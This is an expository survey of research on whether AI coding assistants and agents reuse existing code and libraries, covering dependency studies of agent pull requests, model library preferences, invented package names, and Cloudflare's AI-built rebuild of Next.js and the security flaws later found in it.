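The easiest remedy is to tell agents to write better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried this with a prompt that listed common bad habits to avoid. It cut GPT-5.5's verbosity by about a third, but across the models tested, the code generally kept deteriorating at much the same rate from stage to stage. The share of stages that GPT-5.5 fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. This wasn't a good test of telling agents to reuse code, since the prompt didn't tell them to look for code to reuse. It also included a warning against "a ton of helper methods", which often let parts of a program share code.

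Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally follow these instructions, and explore and test more as a result, but don't solve significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness from them in three Python repositories.

These results leave open whether such files can increase reuse. In RepoReuse, the list of functions more than doubled reuse of the agent's own code without changing the share of tasks it solved, so a study that measured only correctness would have found no benefit. Agents tend to follow these files, so an instruction to search a particular folder before writing a new function might increase reuse, but neither study tested one.

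There is better evidence for providing a list of functions, but the lists in RepoReuse never had more than twelve entries. A large company's repository may contain tens of thousands of functions, far too many to describe at the start of every task.

*Super Library Agent* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping an index of short summaries, one for every block of code. A language model searches the summaries for blocks that do the same job, even when their wording differs. In the payroll example, it could match `clean_name` with `normalize_employee` because both summaries would mention simplifying names.

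In Sung and colleagues' system, an agent writes each new program, a second agent moves duplicated code into a shared library, and a third changes the existing programs to use it, so reuse doesn't depend only on the agent that writes the program. They tested the system on groups of eight related websites and groups of four programs that reproduce AI research papers. The programs worked about as well as ones that agents had written independently. For the websites, the system also significantly reduced the amount of code and the share of it that was redundant.

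The index was one of several additions, so its own contribution is unclear. A simpler version, in which a single agent looked for shared code and updated the programs without these additions, concentrated more of the websites' complexity in a few large functions. Merging duplicates can also break programs, for example if an agent moves `clean_name` into a shared library and overlooks a program that still calls the old copy.

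## Whether developers who use AI import more libraries or fewer

An assistant that overlooks functions in the repository it is working in may still use many outside libraries. The main evidence comes from Daniotti et al. (2026), a study in *Science* of more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub. It found that when Python developers used more AI, they also tried more new combinations of libraries. The increase was small, though, and may only mean that the developers were writing more code.

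### How to recognise AI-written code

Developers rarely record which functions AI wrote for them, so Daniotti et al. trained a classifier to identify AI-written code. They began mostly with Python functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. The human-written and AI-written functions did much the same jobs, so the classifier had to distinguish them by how the code was written.

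The classifier scores each function by how likely it is to be AI-written. In tests on new functions, a randomly chosen AI-written function scored higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time. The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots.

Even a good classifier raises some false alarms, which would make AI use look too high. The study's first preprint, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), explains how they corrected for this:

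$$\text{AI share} = \frac{d - f}{t - f}$$

Here *d* is the share of all functions that the classifier flags as AI-written, *t* is the share of AI-written functions it flags, and *f* is the share of human-written functions it flags. In an invented example, the classifier flags 95% of AI-written functions, 10% of human-written ones, and 35% of a country's functions overall. AI then wrote about (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 29%, of that country's functions. The study's actual estimate for the United States at the end of 2024 was also 29%.

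### Comparing developers with themselves

People who like new technology may be quick to try both AI and new libraries, so comparing AI users with non-users could be misleading. Daniotti et al. instead compared each developer's output in different quarters, using the 100,097 developers in the United States. The preprint gives the equation:

$$\log(N_{i,q} + 1) = \beta \times \text{AI}_{i,q} + \eta_i + \tau_q + \varepsilon_{i,q}$$

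*N* is a count for developer *i* in quarter *q*, such as the number of commits or new library combinations. AI is the share of the developer's code that AI wrote. η removes lasting differences between developers, and τ removes changes that affected everyone in a quarter. The equation therefore relates changes in a developer's AI use to changes in their output.

According to these estimates, a developer who goes from no AI use to 29% makes 3.6% more commits and tries 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. A new combination means libraries that the developer hadn't previously used together, according to Corvinus University of Budapest, where one of the researchers works. The increase in new combinations barely changed when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so obscure packages don't explain it.

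The preprint used a different sample, of about 200,000 developers and 80 million commits. It found that, at 30% AI use, developers made 2.4% more commits, used 2.2% more libraries that were new to them and used 3.5% more new combinations of libraries.

#### A scale effect

Commits that added a library rose by 3.6%, the same as commits overall, so a given commit was about as likely as before to add a library. New combinations per commit fell by about 1% in the *Science* version (1.027 / 1.036 = 0.991) and rose by about 1% in the preprint. Differences this small could easily be noise.

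Library use seems to have grown in step with the amount of work. If AI-written code had been replacing libraries on a large scale, the share of commits that add a library should have fallen. The study is therefore decent evidence against large-scale displacement up to 2024, at least in open source Python. It's weaker evidence that AI makes developers more inclined to reuse code.

However, commits are an imperfect measure of work. If AI doubled the code in each commit and imports per commit stayed the same, developers would be importing half as many libraries per line of code.

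#### Experienced developers

Senior developers accounted for almost all of the gains. At 29% AI use, their commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant increase. A figure caption in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* describes the same pattern for the range of libraries developers used and for their use of new ones.

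AI wrote about 37% of the code by people who had just joined GitHub and 27% of the code by the most experienced users, so newcomers' lack of use can't explain this. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. Senior developers may also know which libraries exist, and so ask for a suitable one by name.

The result for early-career developers wasn't statistically significant, so the overall 2.7% is a poor guide to what AI does for beginners, though AI may still have affected them.

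### Whether AI caused the increase

The comparison accounts for lasting differences between developers, but not for changes in what they were working on. A developer who has built websites for years might start a project to analyse satellite images. They would need unfamiliar libraries with or without an assistant, and they may use AI more because the subject is new to them. AI use and imports of new libraries would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that their design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

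Daniotti and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's false alarms alone could have produced the result. This could happen if people who explore new libraries tend to write the kind of code that the classifier mistakes for AI. The researchers repeated the analysis on data from before 2022, when nearly everything the classifier flagged must have been a false alarm, and found no statistically significant link.

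That is only mildly reassuring. For new library combinations, the estimate of β in this test was 0.066, more than half the 0.108 in the preprint's main analysis. The test used about a quarter as many observations, so it could have missed a real bias. It also can't rule out the satellite-image problem, which would arise only once developers could use AI.

Some errors probably make the estimated effects too small. The preprint estimates a developer's AI use from only eight functions at a time, and the random noise in this measure usually pulls estimated effects towards zero. Using more functions gave larger effects.

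### More libraries, but perhaps less use of each

Importing a library shows that a developer has started using it, but not how much they use it. For example, a programmer might use 10 libraries and call each of them 20 times, for a total of 200 calls. A year later, the programmer might use 11 libraries but call each only 12 times, because an assistant writes many of the simpler functions. The programmer would then be using 10% more libraries but making about a third fewer calls, 132 in total.

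The study would detect the extra library but not the missing calls. It also counts the libraries developers add without subtracting the ones they remove, so someone who adds a mapping library and replaces three small packages with generated code would appear to use more libraries.

Counts of new combinations can also exaggerate the change, because adding one library to a file that already imports nine others can create nine new pairs. Many imports add no new dependency. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), agents imported libraries in 29.5% of pull requests but added new dependencies in only 1.3%.

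### Evidence from after 2024

The *Science* data end about two months before the first preview of Claude Code, so they mostly cover autocomplete and chatbots. Developers using those tools usually had to install libraries and diagnose any failures themselves. An agent can do both, which makes unfamiliar libraries easier to use, but it can also write and test code to replace a library.

Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, provide some evidence on coding agents, although they measured programming languages rather than libraries. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers before and after their first commit that credited Claude Code as a co-author, and compared them with developers who adopted it later. Before adoption, the average developer worked in 0.9 languages a month. In the month of adoption, that number rose by 2.5.

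This suggests these developers also began using new libraries. A Python programmer who starts writing Rust can't simply reuse their Python packages, and has to find Rust ones or have the agent write the code. The study doesn't show which they did.

Part of the jump must come from developers installing Claude Code because they had just started a project in an unfamiliar language. Quispe and Xu acknowledge this and don't treat their estimates as settled causal effects. About two-thirds of the increase remained when they excluded every commit that credited Claude, so the agent's own output doesn't explain all of it. The lasting part of the increase came from developers doing more work across more languages, while the number of languages in each commit didn't grow. This pattern resembles the scale effect in the *Science* study.

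### What chat models import and what people import

Researchers can also look for displacement by giving a model and a person the same problem and comparing the libraries they use. *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024) compared the imports in accepted answers to 10,000 Python questions on Stack Overflow with those in code written for the same questions by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. It separated third-party libraries, which programmers have to install, from standard ones that come with Python.

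| | ChatGPT | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party imports | 5,377 (48.3%) | 5,891 (38.7%) |
| Standard imports | 5,029 (45.2%) | 7,538 (49.6%) |
| Other imports | 730 (6.5%) | 1,778 (11.7%) |
| All imports | 11,136 | 15,207 |
| Distinct third-party libraries | 437 | 720 |

In Latendresse and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT imported third-party libraries 9% fewer times than people did. These libraries still made up a larger share of its imports (48.3%, against 38.7% for people) because it made proportionally even fewer imports of other kinds, including a third fewer from the standard library. The paper concludes that ChatGPT used third-party libraries nearly 10% more often, but this is based on shares of all imports, not of answers.

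The counts don't prove that ChatGPT reuses less code, either. The sample included only questions whose accepted answer contained at least one import, while ChatGPT could answer without any. It left out questions that people had answered without a library but for which ChatGPT might have imported one. This selection raises the human import count relative to ChatGPT's by an unknown amount.

The model is now several generations old, so those results are mainly of historical interest. A follow-up by Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, tested six newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek V3. Third-party libraries made up 54% of the distinct libraries these models imported, which the researchers interpret as a strong reliance on outside packages.

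That conclusion needs a human baseline, which the follow-up lacks. The 2024 study provides a rough one. Counted the same way, third-party libraries made up 57.8% of the distinct libraries in people's answers and 57.2% of those in ChatGPT's, so 54% is unremarkable. The follow-up is also small, with 112 questions and 87 distinct libraries across all six models.

### Popular libraries and new ones

Total reuse could stay the same while fewer projects use newer libraries. Suppose 1,000 new projects need a library for drawing charts. Without AI, 700 choose the best-known library and 300 choose newer ones. With AI, 950 choose the best-known library and 50 choose newer ones. All 1,000 projects still reuse a charting library, but the newer libraries have lost five-sixths of their users.

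Models favor old, popular libraries because they learn from existing code, which contains many examples of those libraries and few or none of one released last month. If developers publish code that a model wrote, the next model has even more examples of the popular libraries to learn from.

#### Which libraries models choose

In the 2024 ChatGPT study, ChatGPT used more established libraries than people did. The median third-party library in its code had 430 stars on GitHub (users give stars to projects they like) and was about 13 years old, compared with about 24 stars and roughly 10 years in people's answers. The six models in the follow-up also tended to use popular libraries, with a median of 6,962 stars, but the median age was only about eight years. The two studies used different questions, so the lower median age doesn't show that newer models tend to use younger libraries.

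*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested which libraries eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose for 525 Python tasks that didn't name one. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, so the results don't show whether they would otherwise have written the code themselves.

Each model used 32–39 distinct libraries across all 525 tasks. The tasks' own reference solutions used 34, so the small number is due more to the tasks than to the models. Twist and colleagues regard it as a lack of diversity, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

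Their other results are more persuasive. In up to 45% of cases, models used NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, when the reference solution didn't. The researchers also asked each model 100 times to write the first code for a database project, and each of the eight used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of its answers. A hundred human programmers would probably have disagreed more. The models also tended to choose established libraries, even when a competitor was gaining GitHub stars faster.

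Using the tools a model suggests most often can also be practical. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models more often write working code with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche or emerging ones. A developer who chooses a new framework may therefore get less help from an assistant, even if the framework is better.

Popular libraries attracted more users long before AI, often for good reasons such as better documentation and more people looking for bugs. The models in these studies had to rely mainly on their training data, but a current agent can read a new library's documentation before using it. A developer can also tell the agent which library to use, so the bias may matter most when the developer leaves the choice to the agent.

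#### Whether new libraries are losing out

In the preprint of the *Science* study, Daniotti and colleagues counted both libraries that were new to the individual developer and libraries that nobody in their data had used before. Greater AI use was associated with more libraries that were new to the developer, but with no significant increase in libraries that were new to everyone. AI may have helped people discover libraries that others already used, without making them more likely to be the first to try one. The evidence is thin because very few imports can be the first of their kind, so an effect would be hard to detect.

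People haven't stopped publishing new libraries. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, compared growth in the number of new packages a month before ChatGPT, between its release and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025, and since then:

| Average yearly growth in new packages | Before ChatGPT | ChatGPT to February 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
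| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

The recent acceleration in new packages remained after Malo and colleagues removed many that never got a second release. They warn that spam, changes in registry rules and a changing population of developers could also have contributed. More new packages also don't necessarily mean more reuse, since a package may never have a user besides its author. If assistants keep recommending the same libraries while the number of new ones grows this quickly, it will become harder for an average new library to attract users.

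Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied a related kind of concentration, in which the same people keep producing the successful packages. They measured success by how many other packages came to depend on a contributor's work, and estimated how much of a contributor's continued success came from a lasting personal advantage, such as skill or fame. Once they allowed for contributors getting older, they detected no change in how much that advantage mattered after ChatGPT's release.

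This is weak evidence that AI has not changed competition between libraries. The estimated change was +0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23. The personal advantage accounted for only about a fifth of continued success in the main analysis, so the interval includes substantial changes in either direction. Ibrahim and Zaki also judged work at least two years after it began, so their results can't cover packages from the agent era. And a famous author's new package could do well while packages by unknown authors struggle.

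A better test would compare projects that rely heavily on AI with similar ones that don't, tracking what share of each group's new dependencies are libraries less than, say, two years old.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes import packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. In a 2024 test with the same prompts, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Installing an invented package usually fails, and an agent can notice the error and try something else. But an attacker can publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. In Churilov's test, 104 invented names were common to all five models, which makes good targets easier to find, though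 people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months.

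## The dependencies that coding agents add to real projects

Coding agents send their work to real projects as pull requests, sets of changes that others can review before merging. The changed lines show whether an agent imported a library or added a new dependency. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the main source of this data, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

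Most research uses a subset of the collection, with 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459. The collection ends on 1 August 2025, so the results mostly describe an early version of Codex. AIDev includes pull requests that show signs of an agent, such as a bot account or label, so it probably misses code that people wrote with an agent and submitted in their own names.

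### Many imports, few new dependencies

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang, covers 26,760 pull requests to repositories in four programming languages. Agents added imports in 29.5% of the pull requests but new dependencies in only 1.3%. The 345 pull requests that added dependencies introduced 2,128 in total.

The agents imported 3,988 different third-party libraries across 1,832 real projects. This is a far wider variety than chat models use on short exercises, though so many real projects also need many more kinds of library than a set of exercises.

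Twist and Zhang counted an import only if the agent added it. If a file already imported a date library and the agent called it in ten new places, none of those calls counted. The study therefore understates how much agents use libraries that a project already has.

| Language | Pull requests | Import an external library | Add a dependency | Average additions, where any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 38.1% | 9 (0.1%) | 10.6 |
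| Python | 7,190 | 26.6% | 200 (2.8%) | 6.2 |
| Go | 10,107 | 3.2% | 16 (0.2%) | 12.7 |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.2% | 120 (6.1%) | 4.9 |

Agents imported external libraries in 2,847 TypeScript pull requests but added a dependency in only nine. That is strikingly few for a language whose programmers install packages for very small jobs. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents add few dependencies because they have trouble installing packages. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why agents added dependencies more than 20 times as often in Python as in TypeScript.

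The way projects list their dependencies suggests another explanation. Each project has a manifest, a file that names the packages it needs. In a simple Python manifest, a new line might read:

```
numpy>=2.0
```

In a JavaScript manifest, it might read:

```
"dayjs": "^1.11.0",
```

Every line of the Python file names a package, so the new line is easy to recognise. The JavaScript line looks like any other setting, and only the heading "dependencies", higher up in the file, shows that it names a package. A record of changes includes only a few lines around each edit, so the heading is often missing. A program that relied on the heading would miss most single additions, but it would still catch a new manifest, because the heading is also new.

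The results fit this explanation. The nine TypeScript pull requests added an average of more than ten dependencies each, and the most common were typescript and vite, which developers typically install when they set up a project. Go manifests also often group packages under a heading, and Go likewise has few pull requests with many additions on average. C# manifests usually label every dependency on its own line, and C# has the highest rate.

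This is still a guess, because Twist and Zhang don't explain how their program handles missing headings. They did check 100 sets of changes per language by hand, but a random sample of that size might have included hardly any manifests.

### A count eleven times as high

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found 53,277 dependency changes across all 33,596 agent pull requests. About 24,000 of the changes (45%) were additions, more than eleven times Twist and Zhang's total. Removals made up 29.5% and version updates 25.5%. The paper doesn't report how many pull requests contained an addition, so its results can't be compared directly with the 1.3%.

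#### Seven ecosystems instead of four languages

Singla and colleagues cover seven ecosystems (each a registry and its tools) but don't list them all. Twist and Zhang's four languages account for 80% of the pull requests. If both counts were right, the other 6,836 pull requests would have to contain nearly 22,000 dependency additions, or 3.2 each, 40 times the average in Twist and Zhang's data.

Java can't fill that gap. In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) searched the same collection for changes to the files of four build tools, including Maven and Gradle, which Java projects use to declare dependencies. After checking by hand, they found only 387 pull requests with real changes, and each would need more than 50 additions to fill the gap.

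Whether a study includes Rust could matter more. Twist and Zhang left it out because they couldn't tell external packages from the internal ones that often make up a Rust project. If Singla and colleagues included Rust and counted internal packages, some of the dependencies they found would be the project's own code.

Twist and Zhang also assigned every pull request to a single language. Many Python projects have a website written in JavaScript, with its own manifest. If they checked only the Python manifests in those projects, they missed any packages that agents added to the website.

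#### Different ways of counting

AIDev stores changes commit by commit. Suppose an agent adds a date package in its first commit, removes it in the second and puts it back in the third. The pull request adds one dependency, but counting every commit gives two additions and a removal. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) avoids a similar problem by combining the records for each file. Singla and colleagues don't say whether they combined them this way.

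Lock files are another possible source of error. They record every package that a project installs, including packages needed only by other packages, so a single new dependency can add dozens of entries. Twist and Zhang ignored lock files. Singla and colleagues probably did too, since they write only about manifests, but they don't say so.

#### Pull requests that create whole projects

Twist and Zhang report that a small number of pull requests set up entire projects and added many dependencies at once. Two hundred pull requests with 100 additions each would account for most of the 24,000, so the higher total doesn't necessarily mean that agents add packages often. These pull requests don't explain the gap by themselves, because both studies should have counted such projects in the four languages they share.

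Neither paper shows which total is more accurate. Both teams have published their code, so someone could run both programs on the same few hundred manifest changes and compare the results by hand. For now, 1.3% looks too low, mainly because of TypeScript and Go, and 24,000 may be too high.

### Why humans changed more dependencies

Singla and colleagues found 117,062 dependency changes in total. Subtracting the agents' changes leaves 63,785 for the 6,618 human pull requests in their data, or 9.6 per human pull request, compared with 1.6 per agent pull request. This comparison doesn't show that agents avoid dependencies.

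Humans made more changes of every kind. The paper's figures imply that additions were about 47% of the humans' changes, close to the agents' 45%. If agents avoided adding packages in particular, additions should have been a clearly smaller share of their changes.

A few large pull requests can also distort the averages. For example, if 98 of 100 human pull requests don't touch a manifest, and the other two each change 480 manifest entries to upgrade a library across a repository with hundreds of small packages, the average is 9.6 changes per pull request. Medians, or the share of pull requests with any change, would be much more informative, but Singla and colleagues report neither.

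Agents and humans also worked on different things. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds that about 12% of the agents' pull requests were for documentation and 24% were bug fixes, which seldom need a new package. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares merged pull requests and finds that the humans' tended to touch more files and contain more commits than the agents' did. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether agents and humans had similar tasks, and offer the human figures only as context.

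Many of the agent and human pull requests also came from different projects. When Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agents and humans within the same repositories in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, they could use only 9,616 of the 33,596 agent pull requests. They also removed 1,044 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests (16%) because bots or AI agents had written them.

Bots that only update dependencies probably don't explain the high human average. Version updates were 15.8% of the changes in the human group, or about 10,000. Even if bots made all of them, the remaining changes would still average 9.6 per pull request across the 5,574 that Duma and colleagues kept.

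### Versions with known security flaws

Singla and colleagues also checked whether each dependency version that a pull request added or switched to had a publicly known vulnerability at the time. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574) and humans in 1.64% (659 of 40,110). For both groups, a fixed version was already available for more than 80% of these vulnerable choices.

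The vulnerable versions that agents chose were harder to fix. In 36.8% of cases, the nearest fixed version was a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% for humans. One possible explanation is that agents remember old version numbers from training, since the fix for a very old release may exist only in a much newer one. However, a larger share of the vulnerabilities that humans introduced were rated critical, at 23.3% compared with 12.0% for agents.

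Pull requests can also fix vulnerabilities, by updating or removing a package:

| Dependency changes | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Introduced one | 924 | 659 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

The net figures are a weaker measure of judgement than the rates, because they depend on what the pull requests were for. A maintainer who spends a day clearing security warnings, or who deletes an abandoned example project with 50 outdated packages, will have an excellent score, while an agent asked to add a button has little chance to fix anything.

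Bots could also have made some of the fixes attributed to humans. According to *Who Said CVE?* (2026), the bots that most often cite vulnerabilities in these repositories are Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates. Singla and colleagues kept all 6,618 pull requests in their human group, including those that Duma and colleagues later removed.

The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% is better evidence because it compares similar choices. But the gap is about eight in every thousand, and one badly outdated project template could supply dozens of vulnerable versions. Humans introduced more vulnerable versions per pull request, about 10 for every 100 compared with 3 for agents, because they changed many more dependencies.

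### How DepDec-Bench would score dependency choices

Real pull requests seldom show whether a new dependency was necessary, so Singla and colleagues propose DepDec-Bench, a benchmark whose designers decide in advance what a good choice would be. An agent would receive a copy of a repository and a task. The benchmark would run the usual tests and score the agent's choice of dependencies separately.

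In some tasks, the project already has a suitable package. In one example, the agent must fix how a project that already has the Python package dateutil reads dates in a standard format. The agent passes if it calls dateutil's function, and fails if it installs another package or writes its own date parser. It would get credit for reuse only if a runtime record, such as a log of loaded packages, includes dateutil.

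Other tasks justify a new dependency. In one, the agent has to check a cryptographic signature. It passes if it uses an approved package and fails if it writes the cryptography itself, even if its code works. Some tasks need no new dependency because the standard library or the project's own code is enough, and the agent incurs a penalty if it installs a package anyway. The last group tests whether the agent avoids vulnerable or forbidden releases when it changes a dependency's version.

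Each task would come in two forms. In one, the prompt states the rules, such as "no new dependencies", to test whether the agent follows instructions. In the other, the agent doesn't see the rules and must use its own judgement. The second form is more relevant to whether agents displace code reuse, but also more debatable, since competent programmers disagree about when a package is worth adding. Singla and colleagues accept that some tasks won't have a single right answer.

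They also plan pairs of tasks that are identical except that only one repository has the useful package. An agent that writes its own date parser in both cases is ignoring what the project has, while one that does so only when the package is missing may be cautious about adding dependencies. They plan to compare agents with simple rules, such as "always prefer what is already installed", but not with human programmers.

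### Giving agents identical tasks

Newer experiments give every agent the same tasks, which avoids the problem of comparing agents on different ones. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems and wrote a task around each one without naming it. One task, for example, is to create a Python project that does heavy calculations with arrays, which would suit NumPy. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted each of the 60 tasks three times.

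Opus declared the expected package in 146 of 180 runs, or 81%, and DeepSeek in 139. In nearly all the others, the agent declared no dependency at all. The results varied widely by ecosystem:

| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 (of 30 runs) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 30 | 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 30 | 30 |
| Go | 30 | 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 26 | 25 |
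| PyPI (Python) | 21 | 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 9 | 8 |

The npm result is the clearest sign of possible displacement. Many of npm's most-downloaded packages are tiny, and an agent can easily write a replacement. But people rarely choose some of these packages either, because they are installed automatically as dependencies of larger ones. Sharma and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so it's unclear whether 9 out of 30 is unusually low.

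The experiment also supports the idea that agents remember old versions. Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it declared the package, and DeepSeek in 39%. Both always chose outdated versions in GitHub Actions, which has no standard command for adding the latest version, and the agents typed one from memory. They never did in npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that fetch the newest release. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents chose some old releases deliberately to stay compatible with other software.

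YUL is a tool that blocks outdated dependency versions and shows the agent which version to use instead. With YUL, Opus ended up on the latest release in 93% of the cases where it had first chosen an old version, and DeepSeek did so in 96%.

Different agents also list different packages for the same task. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three agents the same 50 tasks in four languages. Agreement between their dependency lists was as low as 7%, and a single agent rarely produced the same list twice. The researchers also found a wide gap between the packages an agent declared and those the program loaded when it ran. A declared package that never loads adds to the dependency count without saving any work, so counts from manifests can overstate reuse.

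Instructions may change these choices. Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex build five programs, including a web server, in stages that each offer a choice between using a library and writing new code. Some runs will include a note telling the agent to prefer existing libraries, others a note to prefer its own code, and others no note. The plan dates from June 2026 and has no results yet. If a one-line note changes most of the choices, how much agents reuse will depend heavily on what their users tell them.

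## Rebuilding a library with AI instead of depending on it

A project can also drop a library and have an AI assistant write a replacement. Counts of removed dependencies can't show how often this happens, because a project may also remove a package when it switches to another one or deletes a feature. Most of the evidence comes from a few projects whose developers described what they did. These are selected examples, and several made the news because they were unusual, so they show what AI can replace but not how often it does.

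### Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js

Next.js is a framework, a large library that provides the overall structure of a program. Developers use it to build websites with React, a library for user interfaces. Vercel maintains Next.js and sells hosting for these websites. Cloudflare sells a competing service, Workers, but Next.js sites were awkward to run there. The open source project OpenNext converts the files that Next.js produces to work on other companies' servers, but new versions of Next.js could change those files unpredictably.

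In February 2026 Cloudflare announced a replacement for Next.js called vinext. Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, describes building it by directing Claude through more than 800 sessions. Claude wrote almost every line. The work took one engineering manager less than a week and cost about $1,100 in model fees. By then vinext covered 94% of the Next.js API, the functions and settings that programmers use. Cloudflare had tried to build a replacement once before and failed.

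The $1,100 excludes Faulkner's salary and covers only a first version, which Cloudflare called experimental. Even so, when Cloudflare announced vinext, a beta version of the US government website CIO.gov was already running on it.

#### What vinext kept

Faulkner lists four things that made the project possible: a well-documented API, a thorough set of tests, a good build tool to start from, and a capable model. The first three were other people's work, and Faulkner writes that the project wouldn't have gone nearly as well if any of the four had been missing.

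| Part of Next.js | What happened to it in vinext |
|---|---|
| Code for routing, caching and rendering pages | Claude wrote new code |
| Function names, settings and file layout | Stayed the same, so that existing sites could switch |
| Documentation and tutorials | Claude had learned from them in training |
| Tests | Faulkner ported some of them directly |
| Turbopack, the build tool | Vite, another open source tool, took its place |
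| React | Stayed |

The tests mattered most while Claude was writing vinext. A test might request the page `/shop/shoes` and check that the right product appears. Claude wrote a piece of vinext, ran the tests, and used the error message from any failure to try again. The tests therefore worked as a specification that a computer could check the code against, and Next.js's developers had spent years writing them. Claude also sometimes read Next.js's source code to track down a bug, so the code that vinext replaced was also of some use.

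A website that switches from Next.js to vinext replaces one dependency with another, and it still needs Vite and React. Next.js loses a user, but the amount of code reuse may hardly change.

Cloudflare has since used agents to build EmDash, a successor to WordPress, the software behind many websites. Cloudflare's *Introducing EmDash* (2026) describes two months of work on the project. EmDash also relies on an existing framework, Astro.

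#### Faults that the tests missed

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, replied on X that Vercel had found seven security flaws in the "vibe-coded" framework. Two were critical, two high, two medium and one low in severity. He also offered Vercel's help.

Vercel had a commercial reason to criticise vinext, but other people found serious flaws too. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, report that their security company, Hacktron, found 45 possible flaws with its automated scanner and confirmed 24 by hand, including a few that Vercel had also found. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, reports another critical flaw. Hacktron and Sanglé-Ferrière’s company both sell tools for finding such flaws, but Cloudflare fixed the ones that Hacktron reported.

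Two of Hacktron's examples show how code can pass thousands of tests and still be unsafe. In the first, one user could receive another's private data when several people used a site at the same moment. This never happened in the tests because they sent only one request at a time.

The second involved caching, which means storing a response so that the server can reuse it. Next.js avoids sharing stored responses when a request contains login details. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, this rule came from past failures on real websites and is not in the documentation or the tests. Claude had no specification to learn it from, and vinext could send one user's profile to everybody.

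These flaws don't prove that AI writes less secure code than people do. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that first versions written by humans are just as fragile, and nobody has audited a human-written rebuild of Next.js for comparison. But the caching flaw shows that a rebuild can copy everything covered by the original project's documentation and tests and still lack some of what the project's maintainers learned.

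#### After the first week

An early README (a project's introductory page) for *vinext* warned that humans had not reviewed most of the code line by line. The first beta came out about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. A later README, copied on Best of JS's *vinext* page, still says that vinext can't replace Next.js in every application and calls OpenNext the safer choice. But Cloudflare's *OpenNext adapter* page, updated in August 2026, recommends vinext for new Next.js applications on Workers.

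Cloudflare also has to build a vinext version of every stable feature that Vercel adds to Next.js, and the README mentions plans to follow changes to Next.js commit by commit. Vinext therefore continues to reuse Vercel's design decisions even though it has replaced Vercel's code.

### How maintainers responded

If good tests make a library easy to rebuild, its owners may want to hide them. The day after Cloudflare's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison thought he had found an example. *tldraw issue* (Willison, 2026) linked to a proposal by the makers of tldraw, a library for drawing on a shared canvas, to move their tests to a private repository. The company requires a paid licence for commercial use, so a free copy could cost it money.

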